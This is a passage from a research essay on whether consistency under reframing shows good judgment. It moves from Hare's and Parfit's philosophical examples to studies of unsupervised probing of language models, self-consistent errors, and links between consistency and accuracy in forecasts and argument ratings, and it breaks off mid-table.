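The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains this with an example from Hare's book *Freedom and Reason* (1963). A owes money to B, who owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to put their debtors in prison. If B says "I ought to put A in prison", B relies on a principle that applies to all creditors, so B must also accept that C ought to put B in prison. B is unlikely to accept that. The argument has some force even if B has no debts, because the principle also covers what should happen if B were in A's situation.

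Hare acknowledged that a fanatic could escape his argument. Someone may believe so strongly that debtors deserve a hard time that they would sincerely accept prison for their own debts. Philosophy Now's *RM Hare 1919 2002* gives a more extreme example, a Nazi who wants all Jews killed and accepts that he should be killed too if he turned out to be Jewish. His verdict is monstrous even though it stays the same when he imagines himself as the victim.

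Hare later tried to close this gap by arguing that an ideal is a kind of preference, and that anyone who makes a moral judgment must weigh all the preferences it affects as if they were their own. The debtors' wish to stay out of prison will then usually outweigh the fanatic's wish to see them suffer. This makes Hare's theory a form of utilitarianism in which the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences overall.

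Many philosophers doubted that people commit themselves to such a specific theory just by making moral judgments. Even if they do, the commitment comes from the requirement to weigh everyone's preferences equally, which goes far beyond giving the same verdict from both sides. And a fanatic's ideal could still outweigh other people's preferences if enough people held it strongly.

### Indifference to Tuesdays

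The fanatic has a moral cause, but Derek Parfit imagined someone whose consistency serves no purpose. In an interview with the journal Cogito (1995), Parfit described him as a man who cares equally about his whole future, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Monday or Wednesday.

A tester could reword this choice, list Wednesday first or give dates instead of days of the week, and the man would still choose Tuesday every time, as long as he could look up which date was a Tuesday. His choices are consistent, so his mistake, if he is making one, is that he gives no weight to the fact that agony on a Tuesday hurts as much as agony on any other day.

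Philosophers often distinguish two senses of "rational." Fogal's *Rational Requirements and the Primacy of Pressure* describes one, in which being rational means responding correctly to the reasons you have. In the other, it means having attitudes that fit together. Parfit's man seems rational in the second sense but irrational in the first.

Sharon Street disagrees about the first. Her 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", people with bizarre values that fit together perfectly. Another standard example is a Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer. On Street's view, people's reasons come from their own values once those values are coherent, so if Parfit's man really is coherent, he has no reason to avoid agony on Tuesday and isn't overlooking anything.

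Street thinks this sounds absurd only because people haven't imagined the man in enough detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, sets out the argument. If the man's indifference ends at midnight on Monday, he will spend Tuesday desperately trying to undo his own plans, almost as if a different person had taken over his body. If the indifference lasts through Tuesday, he may observe his pain calmly, like a monk walking on hot coals. He would then hardly be suffering, and it makes sense to prefer a pain you don't mind to one you do.

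Chappell replies that the calm version changes the example, because the pain is no longer as bad as it would be on another day. To keep everything equal, he imagines a machine that can produce any experience. The man must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday, with the machine making him believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he wasn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as before.

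This is a good reply, but it relies on an intuition that Street could reject. Parfit's related argument starts from a similar intuition. As T. R. Edward summarises it, someone who doesn't care about future agony still has a reason to avoid it. They would have no such reason if reasons depended only on present desires, so reasons must depend on something else. Anyone who already thinks that reasons come from a person's own attitudes will deny that this person has a reason to avoid the agony.

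We can assess a judge without settling whether Parfit or Street is right. Suppose Parfit's man is a doctor, and a patient asks whether to have a mildly painful operation on Wednesday or an agonising one on Tuesday. If the doctor recommends Tuesday, Parfit would say that he ignored an obvious reason. Street should also call this bad advice, because the patient's reasons come from her own values, and she cares about pain on Tuesdays. So someone with strange but coherent values can be a terrible judge of what other people should do, even if he may have nothing to correct in his own life.

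### Would complete coherence help?

A defender of consistency could say that all these judges have passed too narrow a test. The judge who always favours landlords probably also believes that nobody should pay for damage they didn't cause. That belief conflicts with the verdict on the unstained carpet. If the judge made all their beliefs fit together, rather than just their answers to different versions of one question, they would have to give up the bad rule.

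Checking for consistency often exposes a bad moral rule. Most people and most language models have many sensible moral beliefs, so a single bad rule is likely to clash with a lot of them. A tester can look for these clashes without an answer key by comparing verdicts on different questions, as Fluri and colleagues did with forecasts.

But finding a clash doesn't show how to resolve it. Suppose the judge believes three things:

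- Landlords are always in the right.
- Nobody should pay for damage they didn't cause.
- This landlord charged a tenant for damage the tenant didn't cause.

The judge has to give up at least one of these beliefs, and giving up any of them would restore coherence. A sensible judge drops the first, but a fanatic about property drops the second and ends up just as coherent. Becoming coherent therefore tends to improve judges whose beliefs are already mostly right, while a judge who starts with mostly bad beliefs may become coherent by losing the few good ones.

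According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, Kantian constructivists hold that moral obligations follow from what it takes to be a rational agent, and so bind every rational being, whatever it wants. If they are right, the fanatic must be incoherent somewhere, even if nobody has found where. Street's view implies instead that an agent could be fully coherent and still care about nothing we call moral.

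If the Kantians are right, complete coherence would rule out the worst judges, but a reframing test still wouldn't detect them. The fanatic's incoherence would lie in a deep conflict between his principles and his own rational agency, and wouldn't show up as inconsistent answers to questions worded with "fair" and "unfair".

### Looking for what a model knows

AI researchers ran into a mathematical version of this problem when they tried to learn what a language model knows without relying on what it says. A model may repeat a popular myth, for example, even if its internal activity contains information that the myth is false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) tried to find this information using consistency alone.

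Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

1. Take a yes/no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Give both texts to the model and record its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes them.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the final word itself matters less.
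4. Train a probe, which is a small classifier, to turn the activations into the probability that each text is true. Call these p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No".

The probe never sees a right answer. Training instead minimises

$$L = \underbrace{\left[p_+ - (1 - p_-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p_+, p_-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

averaged over all the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises indecision. Two answers of 0.5 give a loss of 0 + 0.25, while answers of 1 and 0 give a loss of zero.

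The truth also gives a loss of zero, and Burns and colleagues argued that few other features inside a model would. Across ten datasets and five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, corrected for a preference for one label, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. When misleading examples in the prompt lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, the probes' accuracy did not fall.

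However, a probe that is right about every question gets the same loss as one that is wrong about every question. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe under whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, which required an answer key.

### Why any rule will do

The difficulty goes well beyond telling true from false. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes/no rule whatsoever can satisfy the same conditions as the truth. Let h be a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Now build a probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. Its loss on every question is

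$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min(h, 1 - h)^2 = 0 + 0.$$

The first term is zero because 1 − (1 − h) equals h. The second is zero because h is either 0 or 1, so the smaller of h and 1 − h is 0. The probe gives the same answers as h and has the lowest possible loss. If h is always 1, the probe outputs yes for every question, like the judge who always sides with the landlord.

A real probe's probabilities never quite reach 0 or 1. A second theorem covers this case, using a version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities alike. Take any probe and any rule, and find the questions on which they disagree. For those questions, replace both p₊ and p₋ with 1 minus their value. This reverses the probe's answers but leaves the loss unchanged. For the consistency term, this is because

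$$\left[(1 - p_+) - p_-\right]^2 = \left[p_+ - (1 - p_-)\right]^2.$$

So for any probe and any possible set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers and has the same loss as the original, just as for any set of verdicts on the 20 disputes, there is a judge who gives those verdicts and never flips.

The theorems show that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them. A probe's only input is the model's activations, and the number of letters in a question may be hard to recover from them. So Farquhar and colleagues tested which features trained probes pick up. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, 50%, and many of the probes learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

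In a more realistic experiment, each prompt mentioned whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive, with her opinion again chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have been checking whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end. In another experiment, Alice disliked capitalism and always gave wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the probes matched her wrong answers on that topic but did relatively well on others.

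Burns and colleagues suggested a stricter consistency condition, based on the fact that "A and B" is true only if both A and B are. This condition catches a probe that is wrong about everything. Suppose A is true and B is false, so "A and B" is false. A probe that reversed all three answers would call A false, B true and "A and B" true, which is impossible. But a probe can still pass by giving arbitrary answers to A and B and working out "A and B" correctly from those.

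Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated conditions to have a similar problem. A capable model can represent many people's beliefs, because this helps it predict what they will write. Any one person's beliefs may be as consistent as the truth. By the same reasoning, a method that searched a model for a coherent set of moral views might find those of Hare's fanatic.

### Later methods

A later paper, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), tried to keep probes from detecting the wrong feature. It sorts the activations into groups and adjusts each group separately, so that a prominent feature such as Alice's opinion has less influence on the probe.

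*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) had more success with a richer kind of coherence. Its method searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. Giving every example the same label would create contradictions, so the constant judge fails. The researchers used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels, and it performed about as well as a version trained with human supervision.

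This doesn't refute Farquhar and colleagues, because the labels also had to fit what the model had already learned. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that making a model more coherent improves its accuracy when the original model already closely approximates whatever produced the true answers. The same condition limited the reply about complete coherence.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens in less favourable conditions, using Llama 3.1 models. In one experiment, the task was to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from a pair. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. In another experiment, the prompt asked whether political statements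 were factually correct, but nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

A third experiment is closer to the deposit dispute. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to happen. The political claims have no agreed answer, so a good method would give them middling scores. But every method that used no labels for the task was about as confident about politics as about maths. Canavan and colleagues warn that where there is no answer key, a method like this could keep failing without anyone noticing.

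### Wrong answers that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, examined how common consistent errors are in models' answers to factual questions. For each question, they took the model's answer with random sampling turned off, then sampled 15 more answers. They counted a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning as it, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

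They tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these made up a larger share of their mistakes. Hägele and colleagues found the same trend for Qwen3 on easy questions. On the hardest questions the trend reversed, though the data were noisy.

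Tan and colleagues then tested ways of detecting errors automatically. One of them, semantic entropy, groups a model's answers by meaning and calculates

$$-\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. The result is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread out. A common way to score a detector is to ask how often it rates a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one. A detector that guesses will score 50%. Semantic entropy scored 82–92% on inconsistent errors but only 36–54% on self-consistent ones.

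Part of this failure follows from the definition. Tan and colleagues selected these errors because every sample agreed, but they didn't require the same of the right answers. The errors could therefore look even more certain than the right answers, which would explain scores below 50%. Other kinds of detector also got worse, which is more informative. A classifier that used Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity scored 92% on inconsistent errors in science questions and 79% on self-consistent ones.

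Adding the internal activity of a second model raised the 79% to 87%. Tan and colleagues tried this because different models seem to make different consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Checking a different model's answers may therefore reveal errors that asking the first model again never would. But the Llama model is five times as large and could probably answer many of the questions correctly, so two equally good models might share more errors.

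Tan and colleagues repeated each question word for word instead of reframing it. Answers that stay the same under repetition may still depend on the framing, as they did in Shaik and colleagues' tests. If Tan and colleagues had reworded the questions, some of the self-consistent errors would probably have flipped, but others would have persisted, as many did in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*.

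### Where consistent errors come from

Tan and colleagues guessed that the causes were common misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training. There is some evidence for both. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular myths. Semantic entropy scored only 58% at telling wrong answers from right ones, which fits the idea that models learn the myths from people and repeat them confidently. Rewording a question is unlikely to help if most of what the model read about the subject was wrong.

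*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) points to fine-tuning. Semantic entropy scored 78% on base models, which haven't been fine-tuned, and 51% on fine-tuned ones. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned models ten more times about answers that were confident but wrong, the models repeated the same made-up name or other detail every time for 68.4% of the errors. Fine-tuning can make a model sound certain without making it right, and it can also instil moral leanings that survive rewording, such as the preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found.

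Reasoning before answering can make errors more uniform too. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing anything else. Each model answered every problem eight times. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38% to 51% in the smaller model and from 30% to 49% in the larger one on one set of maths problems. This chance rose in all ten comparisons across five sets of problems.

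The models still made fewer errors with reasoning, and the share of problems they got right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14% on average. But the errors that remained were more likely to repeat. This is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning goes with more erratic errors, because they compared longer and shorter reasoning in models that were already reasoning, while Althoubi compared reasoning with none.

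Finally, a judge who consistently applies one mistaken idea, like the judge who always follows the contract, can repeat the same error in many cases. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models apply a concept in the same way across related prompts. In its medical case study, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after adjusting for the models' scores on standard benchmarks. A model with a wrong idea of when a symptom is dangerous does less harm if it applies that idea only some of the time.

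## Whether more consistent models judge better

A consistent judge can be wrong, but consistency is still a useful sign of good judgment if the two usually go together. Studies so far suggest that they often do, though the link can be very weak. Attempts to make models more consistent have had mixed effects on how well they judge.

### When disagreement equals error

In one special case, a tester can work out a judge's error rate from how often its answers differ between framings. Suppose that, among all the yes/no questions a judge answers with yes in 80% of framings, yes is the right answer to 80%. Two randomly chosen framings of a question then get different answers 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. A single answer is wrong if the judge says yes when the right answer is no (0.8 × 0.2 = 16%) or no when it is yes (0.2 × 0.8 = 16%), so the error rate is also 32%. The rates match because yes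 is the right answer as often as it is the judge's answer, so comparing an answer with the truth is like comparing it with the judge's answer in another framing. Without this assumption, 32% disagreement would prove only that the error rate is at least 16%.

In general, let p be the share of framings in which the judge says yes, and c the share of those questions to which yes is the right answer. Then

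$$\text{error} - \text{disagreement} = (2p - 1)(p - c).$$

Suppose a judge answers yes with probability p, independently of the question and its framing, and yes is right for a share c of the questions. If c equals p, the judge's answers under two framings disagree as often as its answers are wrong. But if p is 0.8 and c is 0.6, the answers disagree 32% of the time and 44% of them are wrong. A judge who sides with the landlord in every framing of every dispute has p = 1, so its answers never disagree. Its error rate is the share of disputes in which the landlord is wrong, 1 − c, and could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

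A bias that pushes answers the same way in every framing therefore adds errors without adding disagreement. Checking whether c equals p requires an answer key, so nobody can assume it for disputes like the one over the deposit.

### A small judge and a large one

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues collected data that happens to show that the equality nearly holds for one model and fails for another. They gave 15,000 pairs of arguments, each pair on a single topic, to two Gemma-4 models, which they call 4B and 31B after their approximate sizes in billions of parameters. The models picked the better argument in each pair twice, once in each order. Crowd workers had already rated the arguments, so the researchers could check the picks against people's preferences.

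| | 4B | 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with no stable pick (a flip or a tie) | 33.5% | 10.7% |
| Stable picks that matched people's preference | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| Error rate, counting pairs with no stable pick as half wrong | 31% | 23% |

The last row follows from the first two. For the small model, the rate of unstable picks is close to the error rate, as in the special case. For the large model, the error rate is more than twice the rate of unstable picks. The large model had a third as many unstable picks as the small one, so a tester without the crowd ratings might conclude that it also made a third as many errors, when it made about three quarters as many.

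The mismatch was greatest for close pairs. Where people barely preferred one argument, the 31B model flipped on only 16.6% of pairs, but its stable picks matched people's preference just 57.1% of the time. Crowd ratings are noisy for such pairs, so some of these disagreements may not be model errors. By contrast, the 4B model flipped on 22.7% of the pairs where people had the strongest preference, but 93.3% of its stable picks on those pairs matched that preference.

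### Rating philosophical arguments

Philosophical questions have no agreed answers to grade against, so a study of consistency and judgment in philosophy needs another measure of quality. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) had experts rate arguments instead of conclusions. People can often agree that a particular objection to utilitarianism is weak, even if they never agree on whether utilitarianism is true.

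One text in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique of this argument is that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, presumably because the premise only reports what someone believes. A second critique is that "all of her beliefs are true" is itself a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same experts rated it 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 mistakenly accepted the first critique and scored its strength at 0.9.

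A model's score on this dataset depends on whether it ranks critiques of the same text in the same order as the expert. Each pair in the wrong order adds a penalty equal to the difference between the expert's two ratings, and the loss is the total penalty divided by the number of possible pairs. If an expert rates three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and a model swaps the last two, the loss is 0.3 divided by 3, or 0.1. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated almost all the critiques, so the score measures agreement with a careful expert rather than truth. A model could also score well by recognising the style of the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves, which are almost always strong.

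Oesterheld (2026) used the dataset to test whether more consistent judges also agree more with the expert. He made 398 slightly reworded versions of critiques and approved each by hand. Models then rated each original and its reworded version 20 to 40 times each.

Measuring consistency here is harder than it sounds. Suppose a model's ratings average 0.5 in the long run for both versions, so rewording has no effect, but single ratings vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. The averages of 20 ratings will still differ a little by chance, and squaring the difference makes it positive whichever way it goes. If X̄ and Ȳ are the averages of n ratings of each version, and μ_X and μ_Y are the long-run averages, then the expected squared difference is

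$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{X} - \bar{Y})^2\big] = (\mu_X - \mu_Y)^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}.$$

In this example the last term is (0.04 + 0.04)/20 = 0.004, which is what a real gap of about 0.06 would produce. Oesterheld estimates this term from the spread of the ratings and subtracts it. This gives an unbiased estimate of the true squared gap, so it is right on average, although a single estimate can be negative.

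He then divides by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset. Otherwise a judge that gave everything nearly the same rating would look very consistent. Suppose judge A's ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.02 and rewording shifts them by 0.01, while judge B's have a standard deviation of 0.3 and rewording shifts them by 0.03. A's squared shift is one-ninth of B's. After the division, A scores 0.0001/0.0004 = 0.25 and B scores 0.0009/0.09 = 0.01, so B is 25 times as consistent relative to the differences it draws between critiques. Oesterheld points out that this correction is also flawed, because a judge can increase its variance by giving lots of 0s and 1s, which may make it easier to be consistent.

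He compared different models using one prompt, and also compared many randomly generated prompts for a single model.

| What varied | Number compared | Correlation (r) | Chance that the more consistent of two is the better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 32 | 0.38 | 62% |
| Prompt and sampling settings of GPT-5 Nano | 116 | 0.24 | 58% |
| Prompt and sampling settings of Claude Haiku 3 | 105 | 0.03 | 51% |

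The last column isn't from Oesterheld. It assumes that both measures follow bell curves, which makes the chance ½ + arcsin(r)/π. A coin toss would pick the better judge 50% of the time, so even the strongest of these correlations helps only modestly.

The first result also depends on leaving out one Qwen3 model that was about ten times as inconsistent as any other. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.19, which could easily be chance. The rank correlation, which one extreme value distorts less, is about 0.35 with or without that model. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent.

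The GPT-5 Nano result matters more for improving models, because developers can change a prompt more easily than a model's general ability. The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0095). It may also be stronger than the measured 0.24, since noise weakens correlations and the uncertainty ranges for nearly all the prompts overlapped. But the same experiment on Claude Haiku 3 found almost no correlation, and Oesterheld couldn't collect more data because that model has been retired.

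In August 2026, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues at Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a broader consistency test for these subjects, called ACCoRD, in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. Models give probabilities and preferences on conceptual questions, and the test checks whether the answers are consistent with each other. For example, a model shouldn't give "insects are conscious and farming them is wrong" a higher probability than "insects are conscious". Models generated nearly 14,000 such constraints, and the researchers checked and approved 567 by hand.

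ACCoRD makes up 20% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and ratings of arguments make up 60%. The announcement doesn't report how well scores on one predict scores on the other. It makes the fairly cautious claim that if a model's answers to a set of ACCoRD questions conflict, nobody should trust its reasoning on that set by default. That could be true even if consistent models judged no better than average.

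### Forecasts

Forecasting allows a stronger test because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues extended the earlier forecasting tests by Fluri and colleagues to ten kinds of check. They tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and o1-preview, on questions from prediction markets and news articles. They compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't). A lower Brier score is better, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

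Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency in two ways, so the table gives two correlations for each set of questions. One measure is based on the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, and the other on a statistical test.

| Check | News questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | −0.36, −0.13 | 0.60, 0.67 |
| Paraphrase | 0.13, 0.24 | 0.57, 0.61 |
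| The chances of A, of B given A, and of both | 0.71, 0.69 | 0.92, 0.87 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.49, 0.66 | 0.62, 0.85 |

The combined correlations are much higher than Oesterheld's. But only the first two checks reframe a single question, and on the news questions they predicted accuracy poorly or in the wrong direction. The third check compares different questions, and may predict accuracy better because it is harder to pass without thinking. A forecaster who says 50% to everything passes the first two checks but fails the third, since the chance of both events should then be 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

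These figures are also uncertain. The comparison on news questions includes only 12 forecasters, and several are the same model with a different prompt. Even if all 12 were independent, a correlation of 0.49 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.8. Paleka and colleagues mention that an earlier study by Raj and colleagues found little or no correlation between consistency under paraphrase and accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test based on popular myths.

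### Which answers to trust

Someone who has already chosen a model may instead want to know which of its answers to trust. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested whether a model's more stable answers are more often right. They put an irrelevant sentence on a related topic before each question, such as one about tourists at an ancient castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They collected 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and measured how much the answers shifted.

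They compared this method with two others: repeating the question word for word and paraphrasing it. The table shows how often each method gave a right answer a higher consistency score than a wrong one, averaged over 16 models. Guessing would give 50%.

| Questions | Repeated | Paraphrased | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 86% | 84% | 92% |
| Facts in long answers | 86% | 83% | 87% |
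| Programming | 81% | 78% | 85% |
| Facts in short answers | 79% | 77% | 82% |
| Common sense | 64% | 63% | 72% |
| High school statistics | 58% | 55% | 60% |

Stable answers were more often right on every benchmark, but the size of the advantage varied a lot. The best predictor of a right answer each time was whether it stayed the same after an irrelevant sentence was added to the question. Paraphrasing the question did slightly worse than repeating it unchanged, so in these tests most of the useful information from paraphrasing was also available from the random variation in the model's answers to the same question.

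General ability can't explain any link between consistency and accuracy across a single model's answers, but question difficulty probably can, because models tend to both waver and make mistakes on hard questions. Consistency can still help a user who only wants to know which answers to check. It is less clear that this would work for moral disputes, which can be hard because the reasons are evenly balanced. A model may also be confident for the wrong reason, such as a habit of siding with whoever is speaking.

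### Forecasters and economists

People's consistency can also help identify good judgment. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) asked people for the probabilities of several related statements. They adjusted each person's answers to make them consistent and gave more weight to people whose answers had needed less adjustment. The resulting group forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than a simple average. The method helps by giving less weight to people who say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea, since it is incoherent to give a 50% chance to each of, say, four mutually exclusive possibilities.

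The evidence from experts is less encouraging. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) surveyed economists about their beliefs on prostate cancer screening, in the study that Arkes and colleagues cite. They checked whether each economist's beliefs satisfied Bayes' rule, which relates the chance of cancer given a positive test to the chance of a positive test given cancer. The economists whose beliefs satisfied the rule were no more accurate than the others.

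These results are compatible. Incoherent answers are a good sign that someone is guessing, and a large group of forecasters answering varied questions will include many who are guessing. Economists know how probabilities should fit together, but they don't necessarily know how accurate a cancer test is. Someone who reasoned carefully from one exaggerated figure would give answers that were consistent with each other but wrong.

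### Ability as a common cause

More capable models may be both more consistent and better judges, in which case consistency could predict good judgment without contributing to it. For example, if ability had a correlation of 0.9 with judgment and 0.42 with consistency, and nothing else connected judgment and consistency, the correlation between them would be 0.9 × 0.42 ≈ 0.38, the same as Oesterheld found across models. The 0.9 and 0.42 are invented, but Oesterheld notes that scores on the argument dataset track general ability closely.

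Paleka and colleagues also attribute part of their correlation to ability. For comparison, they calculated how well errors on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, predicted the same Brier scores. The correlations were 0.55 for market questions and 0.38 for news questions, somewhat lower than for the combined consistency checks. Consistency checks may therefore measure something about forecasting that a knowledge test does not, although with so few forecasters the difference could be due to chance.

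The link can also be hard to see among models of similar ability. *JevBench* (2026) measured the coherence and accuracy of 21 decision models and found a rank correlation of 0.64 between the two. But 14 of the models, all of one type, had accuracies between 82.4% and 89.2%, and the three most accurate ranked seventh, tenth and fifteenth for coherence. Another model was more coherent than one about twenty times its size (69.6 against 64.1) but much less accurate (55.8% against 82.3%). Buyers usually choose between models of similar ability, where consistency seems to help least.

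*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* found that, across ten models, the more consistent ones tended to make more medical mistakes. But individual models were not reliably more vulnerable to mistakes on the concepts they applied more consistently. The study measured consistency by having each model produce something, such as an example of a concept, and then asking it whether the result met the original requirements. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads would seem consistent on many of these tests and might also accept bad medical reasoning. The comparison also covers only ten models, so it is weak evidence that consistency itself causes mistakes.

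Oesterheld's GPT-5 Nano experiment used a single model, so the correlation of 0.24 must come from the prompts or settings rather than from differences between models. Temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, had no significant relation to either measure. Some prompts may have made the model read more carefully, improving both its consistency and its ratings. If so, testing for consistency could still help developers find those prompts.

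### Making forecasts more consistent

A correlation doesn't show what will happen when someone makes a judge more consistent. The simplest way to do so is to ask in many framings and always give the majority answer. In the special case at the start of this section, the majority answer is yes, which is right for 80% of the questions, so the error rate falls from 32% to 20%. Now suppose that yes is right for only 40% of them. The error rate then rises from 56% to 60%. In general, if the judge says yes in a share p of framings, where p is more than half, switching to the majority answer changes the error rate by

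$$(1 - p)(1 - 2c).$$

This is negative only when c is above one half. Adopting the majority answer therefore helps on questions where the majority is usually right and hurts where it is usually wrong.

One way to make forecasts consistent is to change their probabilities just enough to fit together. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its answers so that a trader could not make a guaranteed profit from them. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks the researchers had targeted, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

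Moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent set is guaranteed to improve the accuracy of the set as a whole, but not of each probability in it. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance and its opposite 50%, and the nearest coherent pair is 60% and 40%. If the event happens, the total squared error falls from 0.34 to 0.32, but the error on the event itself rises from 0.09 to 0.16, so the incoherent forecast would have been better for someone who asked only about the event.

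In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on GPT-5.1, a much newer model. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones, such as its opposite or a version with a higher threshold. The researchers scored the results on questions from May to July 2026.

| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
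| Have an untrained language model reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average ten runs of the original forecaster | −6.6% | −42% to −53% |
| Train a second model to reconcile the forecasts | −9.3% | −83% to −86% |

Two methods removed every inconsistency, but one made the forecasts less accurate and the other improved them only modestly. Averaging ten runs improved accuracy more than either, though it wasn't aimed at consistency between questions. The best method trained a small Qwen model to revise related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind all of them. When Yuan and colleagues withheld that reasoning, the improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%.

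An inconsistency seems most useful as a reason to recheck the reasoning. If one forecast takes a recent poll into account and another doesn't, correcting the second makes the pair both more consistent and more accurate. Arithmetic alone can't show which forecast left out the poll. But the Qwen model was also trained on how past events had turned out, which gave it correct answers to learn from. Nobody could train it in the same way on whether landlords had behaved fairly.

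### Making moral verdicts more consistent

The most detailed evidence on moral judgment comes from a training experiment that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in October 2026. They wanted to improve the 4B model's verdicts by rewarding it for arguing well. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels, such as *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to check that each forced a choice between two duties. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the viewpoint of an assigned ethical theory, then compared them in pairs, judging each pair in both orders. Arguments that won more comparisons earned a higher reward, and a pick that changed with the order counted as a tie.

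The researchers then tested the model on other benchmarks, including the perspective swaps from *ELEPHANT* and fables for which it had to choose the right moral from five options. They also gave the untrained model four well-chosen examples in its prompt.

| | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
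| Sided with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not comparable |

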